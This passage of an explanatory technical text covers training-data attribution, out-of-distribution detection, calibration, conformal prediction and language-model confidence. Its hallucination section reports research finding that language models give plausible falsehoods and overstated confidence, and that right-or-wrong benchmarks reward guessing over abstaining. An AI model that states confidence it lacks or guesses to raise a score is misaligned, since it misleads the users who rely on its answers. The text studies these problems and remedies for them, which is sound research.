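With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents for the invented functions. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%, while EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. TRAK's score dropped almost to zero when the training set also contained documents worded like the question but about a different function. BM25, the keyword search method, did well throughout, partly because the invented names were easy to match.

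Another method ranked documents by how similar their final-layer representations were to the question's, and it did badly in every setting. The training examples nearest to an input, such as the dog and elephant photos that Krizhevsky and colleagues displayed, may therefore be a poor guide to which examples caused the prediction.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two causes. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document drowns them out. The usual loss also gives little weight to anything the model has learned well, since

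gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

where p is the probability of the correct token, and the negative log-odds are −ln[p/(1 − p)]. If p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so the tokens that taught the fact almost disappear from the score. This is the same problem as in the linear model, where perfectly fitted examples had no influence.

The researchers switched to negative log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring tokens. In one setting, this raised Grad-Dot's share of correct documents from 1% to 100%. Across six methods, average gains ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

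They also tested the new loss on an existing benchmark of facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. With the largest number of documents removed, the model's accuracy fell by 8% when TRAK chose them using the original loss and by 40% when it used the new one. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Retraining gives better evidence than the rankings because it measures how the documents affected the model. Both tests cover short factual answers, and the model learned the invented facts through fine-tuning on a single task, so we can't conclude much from either result about long answers or ordinary pretraining.

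Attribution is harder to check in pretraining because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pretraining data did not verify that high-scoring examples had the relevant property. A document could score highly for a question about Marie Curie's birthplace because it is a short biography, even if it never mentions Warsaw.

### When "because of these examples" is justified

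The claim that a model gave an answer because of certain training examples is justified if retraining without them changes the answer, and retraining without the same number of other examples generally doesn't. If the claim is about a particular model, retraining should use the same starting weights and data order. If it is about what models generally learn from the dataset, the result should hold over several training runs.

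The examples also have to be considered as a group. If 50 documents state a fact, removing any one of them from the training data may change nothing, but removing all 50 would leave the model unable to state the fact. A list of the most influential single documents may not show this combined effect.

Some predictions don't depend on any small group of training examples. A model that recites an unusual passage may depend on a few documents. But the modular addition network probably doesn't depend on any particular handful of its 3,830 training pairs, because many different selections of pairs would have taught it the same rule. Its answer to 55 + 71 comes from the whole training set and weight decay.

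Researchers can rarely retrain a large pretrained model to run the decisive test, so a ranked list of training documents is a set of candidates for what influenced the prediction. The list deserves more trust if the method has passed retraining tests on similar models and questions. Even a correct list has limited uses. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that most influenced a model aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

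## What happens when an input is unlike the training data?

An image classifier returns an answer for any photo of the right size, even one unlike anything in its training set. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source or population than the training set.

### New populations, corrupted inputs and new classes

Suppose the toy classifier was trained on daylight photos of cats, dogs and cars. Infrared photos of cats would come from a new population. A heavily blurred daylight photo would be a corrupted input, and a photo of a zebra would belong to a new class.

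The blurred cat and the infrared cat are still cats, so the classifier can label them correctly, and its owners usually want it to. It can't label the zebra correctly, because "zebra" isn't one of its possible answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses "covariate shift" for a change that preserves the label and "semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes. Researchers also describe new classes as near or far, depending on how much they resemble the known ones. For this classifier, a wolf would be near and a page of handwriting would be far.

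### Interpolation and extrapolation

A common view is that networks do well between their training examples and badly beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tested this view using a standard definition, under which a model interpolates if a new input lies in the convex hull of the training set and extrapolates if it lies outside. The hull contains every weighted average of the training examples, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

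An input is outside the hull if it goes further than every training example in at least one direction. Such a direction is more likely to exist when there are more dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. It implies that the hull almost never contains a new point if the training set has fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is about 11 trillion when d is 100.

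The same thing happened with real photos, in pixels and in learned representations. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-number representations from a network trained on ImageNet, picked a few of the numbers at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull.

| Test images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
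| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks classify many such images correctly, so being outside the hull can't be what makes them fail.

The layer's own coordinates may not be the right ones for judging whether an input falls within the range of the training data. Suppose turning an animal's head moves its representation along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the training set contains only the two ends. A photo halfway along the arc, at (0.71, 0.71), shows the head at an angle between those in the two training photos, but it lies outside their convex hull, which is just the straight line segment between them.

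In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) looked for such hidden coordinates. He trained an autoencoder to compress the 128 activations of a network's last hidden layer into a few numbers and reconstruct the activations from them. He then fed the reconstructions to the network's output layer. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the network's accuracy, and in those coordinates nearly all test images were inside the hull. With 16 numbers, only about half were inside, which let him compare those images with the ones outside. Distance to the nearest training example generally predicted whether the network was right, but whether an image was inside the hull was not a reliable predictor.

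These were small networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides are probably right, each about a different space. In either space, the hull is a poor measure of unfamiliarity. In the toy classifier, the point (−1, 0) is inside the hull because it is halfway between the average dog and the average car, but it isn't close to either.

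An input's distance from the training data also depends on the choice of coordinates. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) considers a network trained to predict sin(x) from values of x between −π and π. The input 7.28 is well outside that range, but if engineers replace x with the pair (sin x, cos x), 7.28 becomes the same point as 1. This makes the problem easy only because the engineers already know that the curve repeats.

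### High confidence far from the data

Suppose the toy classifier's cats are scattered around their average, (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, and dogs and cars have the same spread around their averages. An unusual input at (15, 5) has logits of 30 for cat, −6.3 for dog and −23.7 for car, so the classifier gives cat a probability above 0.999999. But the input is 13.9 units, or about 28 standard deviations, from the average cat.

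Networks that use max(0, x) behave like this in general. If we move an input far enough in a straight line, eventually no unit switches on or off any more, and each logit becomes

zᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢt

where t is the distance travelled and aᵢ and bᵢ are constants. The gaps between logits then grow in proportion to t. Unless the largest slopes are tied, the probability of one class approaches 100%.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes confident errors far from the training data to the learned function continuing in a straight line, because there are no examples there to make it bend. One of its examples is a network that learns x² from points between −3 and 3. If the last straight piece has the curve's slope at 3, which is 6, the network outputs 9 + 6 × 7 = 51 for x = 10. The correct answer is 100, and more examples between −3 and 3 would not fix the error.

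Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far a photo can be from the training data. The argument shows that a model can be highly confident far from that data, but not that it will be highly confident about every unusual photo.

### Four detectors

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and flags those below a threshold. In these four common scores, higher means more familiar:

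- Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the top class, maxᵢ pᵢ.
- The energy score is ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ). It uses the logits before softmax removes their overall level. (The energy itself is the negative of this.)
- The Mahalanobis score is −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c), where h is the representation, μ_c is the average of class c and Σ is the covariance within classes. It measures squared distance from the nearest class average, in units of the normal spread in each direction.
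- The nearest-neighbour score is −‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖, where u is the representation scaled to length 1 and u₍ₖ₎ is its k-th nearest neighbour among the training representations, scaled the same way.

In the toy classifier, the Mahalanobis score is minus the square of the distance in the last column.

| Input | Top probability | Energy score | Standard deviations from nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
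| Clear cat, (1.5, 0.5) | 0.97 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ambiguous photo, (0.5, 0.8) | 0.51 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Odd input, (15, 5) | over 0.999999 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Zebra, (1.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | 3.8 | 0.3 |

The odd input scores as the most familiar of the four on both top probability and energy, but its Mahalanobis score clearly marks it as unusual. A Mahalanobis threshold of 2.45 standard deviations accepts about 95% of each known class if the scatter follows a bell curve. That threshold also flags the ambiguous photo, even if the photo shows an ordinary dog.

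None of these scores identifies the zebra as unlike the training data. The zebra is closer to the average cat than about 96% of real cats are, so a distance threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject nearly all cats. The classifier never had to learn about stripes, and its last hidden layer doesn't separate this zebra from a cat.

### Easy and hard cases

Li and colleagues tested 14 pretrained image models that classify ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The harder test used ImageNet-OOD, which contains photos of other classes from a larger version of ImageNet. The easier test used Textures, which contains photos of patterns such as stripes. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photos and counted how many unfamiliar photos it also accepted. A detector that guessed at random would accept 95% of the unfamiliar photos.

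| Model | ImageNet-OOD, top probability | ImageNet-OOD, largest logit | Textures, top probability | Textures, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 71% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 71% | 55% | 47% |

Across all the models and three sets of unfamiliar photos, top probability accepted an average of 66.5%.

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reported a similar gap on OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that separates near cases from far ones. Their baseline score compares the direction of an input's representation with those of a few stored training examples from each class. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

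| Known classes | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.5% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 79.4% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | 66.1% | 77.4% |

The drop from CIFAR to ImageNet is hard to interpret because Wang and Xiao stored 80 examples per class for CIFAR but only five for ImageNet. The results also depend heavily on how the score is computed. On separate ImageNet-1K validation data, a version of their score reached 73.2%, below the 84.8% for top probability. Using the same distance scale for all classes raised it to 87.1%, and replacing the stored examples with one average direction per class raised it to 90.2%.

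### Atypical inputs and inputs from elsewhere

Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve the underlying problem, which is that distance and probability scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Distance scores measure whether the input's representation is atypical, and probability scores measure whether the model is unsure which known class to choose.

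A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy on those classes. Its representations of dog photos overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537. Another network, trained to tell automobiles from trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

Familiar photos can also look unfamiliar when a model is unsure how to label them. Many ImageNet photos show objects from several classes, so more than one label could fit. When Li and colleagues used probability scores to distinguish these photos from those in ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

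To find out how much information the representations contained, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar photos. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples. Even with this advantage, the classifier made errors on the hard photos, and its error was still above 5% with the largest model they tested. A nonlinear classifier might separate some of the remaining photos, so their claim that this error is irreducible for any method that uses these representations is too strong.

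In another test, the researchers used the unfamiliar photos to choose which directions in the representation to use in the Mahalanobis score. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a set of nature photos. The representation often contains information that helps detect unfamiliar inputs, but engineers can't tell which directions matter without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

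This is partly a matter of probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds that input x comes from elsewhere are proportional to

p(x | elsewhere) / p(x | training distribution)

Judging whether an input is unfamiliar requires comparing how common it is among unfamiliar inputs with how common it is among familiar ones, but the training set contains information only about the familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unfamiliar ones are scattered around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The number −3 is very rare among familiar inputs, but about 3,000 times rarer among unfamiliar ones. The number 1.5 is fairly ordinary for a familiar input, but 2.7 times as common among unfamiliar ones. A detector based on rarity alone would flag −3 before 1.5, even though 1.5 is more likely to be unfamiliar.

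The critique is most convincing for new classes that resemble known ones, like the zebra. Distance is still useful, because many unfamiliar inputs do land far from the training data. But good results on one set of unfamiliar inputs are weak evidence that a detector will catch others. Guo and colleagues also found that new classes don't always form their own clusters. When they compared digits by their weight gradients in a network trained without 5 to 9, the digits used in training formed separate clusters, but 5 to 9 stayed mixed together.

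### Defences

One defence, outlier exposure, shows the model unfamiliar examples in training and penalises confident answers on them:

loss = cross-entropy on known examples + α × cross-entropy between the outputs on outliers and equal probabilities for all classes

Li and colleagues found that training a model to be unsure about strange inputs improved detection on most of their sets of new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of known classes, such as corrupted photos. This training can also make a model unsure about inputs it should recognise.

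Adding an "other" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in "other" but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Some methods train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. This can help when the training set is too small to determine the answer. But as the number of familiar examples grows, the networks increasingly agree, even on inputs that remain just as unfamiliar. For example, if networks that were never trained on zebras all learn the same features for cats, they may all classify a zebra as a cat.

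Other defences change how the detector measures distance. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) cites Mahalanobis++, a method by Müller and Hein that scales representations to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis score. This helps if length varies a lot among familiar inputs for reasons unrelated to their class, but it can also remove useful information. In the toy classifier, the odd input at (15, 5) and the clear cat at (1.5, 0.5) both become (0.95, 0.32), so a detector that uses only the scaled vectors can't flag one without flagging the other.

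Unusual training examples cause a different problem. In the toy classifier, a badly cropped cat photo that landed far from the other cats would make anything near it look familiar. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) limits this effect by capping how far each coordinate of a stored training representation can be from the average. On ImageNet, this lowered the share of near cases that a nearest-neighbour detector accepted by 5.65%, and performance on far cases stayed the same or improved slightly. The cap would not help with the zebra, because the zebra is close to typical cats.

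Pretraining on more varied data generally helps because the model learns more features. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that those pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet did much better on ImageNet-OOD. The test photos came from that larger version, so these models may have done better partly because the test inputs were already familiar to them.

### Why moving inputs towards known classes can fail

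Wang and Xiao studied why moving each representation towards the nearest known class before scoring it can make detection worse. The adjustment seems sensible if familiar inputs belong near known classes. But a detector has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, so the effect depends on how much each score rises relative to the others.

Suppose a cat scores 0.6 and a zebra scores 0.5. If moving them towards the cat class raises the scores to 0.7 and 0.8, both look more familiar, but their order is now wrong. Wang and Xiao show that, if there are no ties,

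change in AUROC = share of pairs corrected − share of pairs spoiled

where each pair contains one familiar and one unfamiliar input. For small changes, only pairs with nearly equal scores can switch order. The average change over all inputs can therefore point in the wrong direction.

They also prove that no fixed adjustment to a score can improve the ranking for every possible set of inputs. If an adjustment reverses the order of any two inputs, the AUROC falls from 1 to 0 on a test where the familiar input is always the one that originally scored higher and the unfamiliar input is always the other. An adjustment that never reverses or ties a pair leaves the AUROC unchanged if there were no ties to begin with.

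Wang and Xiao tuned an adjustment on ImageNet-1K, where it raised the AUROC on held-out validation data from 71.8% to 72.9%. When they used it unchanged on three other datasets, performance fell in all nine runs, and the average drop on each dataset was between 0.4 and 1.4 percentage points. None of the 20,205 adjustments they checked changed which class was nearest, so moving inputs to the wrong class can't explain the decline.

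The theory explains why adjusting a score can backfire, but not why a particular detector ranks zebras above cats. Wang and Xiao recommend looking at pairs with nearly equal scores. In 14 of 15 runs of a separate experiment with small changes, the average over the closest 5% of pairs correctly predicted whether AUROC would rise or fall. The runs shared images, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent tests.

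### When the model is right about unfamiliar inputs

A model may still classify a flagged input correctly. Rainey and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten kinds of object in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They flagged an image if its nearest-neighbour distance was greater than that of 99% of the reference images.

The table gives the ranges for four networks.

| Test images | Flagged | Classified correctly |
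|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, much higher viewing angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The networks were most accurate on the noise-free simulated images, although the detector flagged far more of them as unusual than it did real images taken from a similar angle. The high accuracy isn't very surprising, since 806 of these 1,345 images were the originals of noisy training images and differed from them only in lacking noise.

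Within a dataset, the flag sometimes helped identify images that the networks were more likely to misclassify. On the real images from a similar angle, the networks correctly classified 52–78% of flagged images and 76–92% of the rest. But across datasets, the share of flagged images predicted accuracy poorly. The detector also flagged every image of random noise and every photo of an everyday object, which suggests that it is more useful for rejecting completely unsuitable inputs than for predicting errors on plausible ones.

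### Language models

There is much less evidence about language models. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar examples, top probability also accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 82.6% of examples from a question-answering dataset. The energy score accepted 95.0% and 88.3%, respectively.

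Both detectors did no better than guessing on the captions. But the caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training set, so the captions come from a new population rather than a new class, and BART may often have labeled them correctly. The question-answering examples come from a different task, so accepting the model's usual labels for them is a clearer mistake.

These results don't apply directly to a model that writes text. It builds answers from a fixed vocabulary, so an unfamiliar subject doesn't require a new output class the way a zebra does. A low top probability may also just mean that several words fit equally well. It is also harder to say what counts as unfamiliar when the training set covers much of the web and outsiders often can't inspect it.

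## How far can a model's confidence be trusted?

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. The cat flap's threshold of 0.9 relied on the classifier being calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of right answers at every level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this condition as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

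### Expected calibration error

A test set contains too few answers at any exact value of p, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
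|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives half the answers in a bin a confidence of 0.81 and gets 91% of them right, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.89 and gets 79% right. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE, even though the confidence in each half is off by 10 percentage points.

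### Single cases and subgroups

A calibrated model can be useless for deciding a single case. If cats, dogs and cars are equally common, a classifier that gives each class a probability of one third for every photo is perfectly calibrated, but it can't be used to decide when a cat flap should open. The Brier score partly solves this problem. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. This classifier scores 0.22, while one that is always right and fully confident scores 0.

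A classifier can be calibrated overall and still be unfair to a subgroup. Suppose a classifier of skin photos is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8. Light-skinned patients make up 80% of those cases, and dark-skinned patients the other 20%. The classifier is right about 90% of the light-skinned patients but only 40% of the dark-skinned ones. It looks calibrated because its average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, yet a doctor who trusted it would be wrong about most of the dark-skinned patients in those cases. Developers can find this problem by measuring calibration separately for each group, which requires enough labelled cases from each.

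### Temperature scaling

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of modern networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, an old 5-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%.

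Guo and colleagues suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training photos correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy loss by raising its confidence, and a larger network has more capacity to do so. In one run, the loss on test photos rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probability estimates were getting worse even as it chose the right class more often. Calibration was also worse with less weight decay, though they don't claim to have established the causes of poor calibration.

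They found that a very simple correction, temperature scaling, usually worked best. It divides every logit by a temperature T before softmax, as software does when sampling a token from a language model. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples held out from training. With T = 2, the toy classifier's probability of cat falls from 97% to 81% for the clear photo and from 51% to 46% for the ambiguous one. Dividing all the logits by a positive number can't change their order, so cat stays in first place for both photos and accuracy stays the same.

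On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which learned a matrix of adjustments, overfitted the held-out photos and raised ECE to 25.49%.

A single temperature can't correct every pattern of errors. Suppose the example of 100 answers has only two classes. A temperature of about 1.7 lowers 0.95 to the correct 0.85, but it also lowers 0.65, which was already correct, to 0.59. The ECE therefore falls only from 0.06 to 0.024.

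The trend that Guo and colleagues found does not hold for some newer image classifiers, which are both more accurate and better calibrated. Developers therefore have to measure calibration for each model.

### When the data shift

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and the new inputs come from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data shifted.

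Calibration can fail when the proportions of cats and dogs change, even if photos of each animal look the same as before. Suppose a classifier was calibrated where cats and dogs were equally common, and it gives a photo an 80% probability of showing a cat, or odds of 4 to 1. In a neighbourhood with four times as many dogs as cats, the correct odds for the same photo are 1 to 1, or 50%. The classifier still outputs 80%, because it can't tell from the photo how common dogs are there. Engineers can correct the odds if they know the new proportions.

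Temperature scaling also does little to correct overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. For the odd input at (15, 5), a temperature of 2 still leaves the probability of cat above 0.999999.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right class. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as requiring no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. For a 90% guarantee, engineers can proceed as follows:

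1. Hold out 99 labelled photos from training.
2. Give each photo a score of one minus the probability that the model assigns to its true class. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.60.
4. For each new photo, return every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

The clear cat photo has a probability of 0.97 for cat and 0.03 for dog, so its set is {cat}. The ambiguous photo has 0.51 for cat and 0.46 for dog, so its set is {cat, dog}.

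The set is guaranteed to include the true class at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee depends on the new photo and the held-out photos being exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new photo's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. The set includes the true class whenever that score is among the lowest 90.

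The same guarantee holds for a bad model, but its sets are larger and so less informative. The average also covers different possible selections of held-out photos. With 99 photos, the true rate for one selection typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, so coverage can be lower for some subgroups. A 90% guarantee could be met with 95% coverage for four fifths of patients and 70% for the rest. Engineers can calibrate separately for groups they know about, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible in general.

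Conformal prediction also doesn't warn about unfamiliar inputs. The odd input at (15, 5) gets the set {cat}, and so does the zebra, to which the classifier assigns a 99% probability of cat. These sets are misleading because a set with one class normally signals a clear case. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these inputs, since they aren't exchangeable with the held-out photos. Versions for shifted data give more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new inputs, but they can't help if no held-out example resembles a zebra. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to catch such inputs, but they have the weaknesses already described.

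### Tokens, claims and stated confidence

A classifier assigns one probability to each class, but a language model's "confidence" can mean several things, including the probability of the next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the model might give "Canberra" only 70% because "a", "the" and "located" could also begin a true answer. If it has already continued with "Sydney, in New South", it will give "Wales" nearly 100%, although Sydney is not the capital.

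The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls with length. An answer of ten tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.35. Researchers often correct for length by taking a root, here the tenth, which gives 0.9, but neither number is the probability that the answer is true. Another approach is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

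Chatbot users mostly see a model's confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this stated confidence is not interchangeable with token probabilities, since a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on the other. Studies disagree about which is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one does better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same.

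*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that stated confidence is just more generated text, because a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right. Some small models fit this description. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

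A model can encode information about its accuracy that its statements don't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in the activations that gave well-calibrated information about accuracy and another that controlled stated confidence. Calibration improved a lot when the researchers read the first signal and steered the stated confidence to match it. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04, but this is weaker evidence of a disconnect, because unrelated directions in a large layer are nearly perpendicular anyway, and two properties can rise and fall together even if their directions are perpendicular.

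A model's stated confidence is also less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sampled several answers to each question, took the most common one, and averaged the confidence the model stated for it. The expected calibration error was 17.6% on familiar kinds of question and 30.5% on others. Extra training on calibration lowered these to 9.7% and 18.2%, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

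### Why training rewards guessing

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining creates them and that later training and testing reward them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Their argument about pretraining turns a language model into a classifier that judges whether a text is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The test is an even mix of valid texts and random errors. Then

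error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the shares of the model's output and of the training distribution that the classifier accepts. The proof counts two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model must write that text with a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier rejects valid texts, a model with a small δ must still put about as much probability on rejected texts as the training distribution does. There are too few valid texts among them to use it all up, so much of it goes to false ones.

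Birthdays are a good example because no pattern predicts them. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training set appear only once. Roughly 20% of further birthday facts would then be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training set, according to a method due to Alan Turing. A model that imitates the training distribution would produce such facts equally often, and nearly all would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the training set contains no errors.

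The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model could answer "I don't know" about every birthday it hasn't learned. Such a model would be miscalibrated as measured by δ, which would be large because the model would usually give that answer far more often than the training text does. Most users would still call it well calibrated, since they care whether its confidence matches its accuracy, not whether it imitates the training distribution.

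Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so a target of 0.75 carries a penalty of 3 points. As with the cat flap's threshold, answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than t.

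### Do better incentives help?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. They compared ordinary answers with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

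The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right. Telling a model the stakes therefore doesn't solve the problem if it can't judge when it is likely to be right.

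Training with different rewards is a more direct test of the incentive argument. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for abstaining during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that incentives matter, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in commercial models comes from benchmarks. *I-CALM* (2026) instead states the payoffs in the prompt when people use a model, so nobody has to redesign the benchmarks first.

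Other researchers question the definition of hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 theory by Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 proof extends, has no standard of truth beyond the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 proof can limit errors to false statements, but it has to assume that the training set contains none.

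### Measurements of recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. Some questions were nearly impossible to answer without guessing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guesses among four options and states 25% each time gets a Brier score of 0.1875.

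| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, the worst score a calibrated model can get. Flash-Lite's 0.367 is therefore clear evidence of miscalibration. The comparison with people is much weaker because it rests on one volunteer who had a minute per question.

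Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests some newer models on factual questions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the percentage of responses that were wrong among all those that weren't right, including partial answers and abstentions. The table uses results from November 2026. Gemini's percentages of right and wrong answers and the last two figures for Claude are calculated from the published figures.

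| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 46 | 68% | 22% | 69% |

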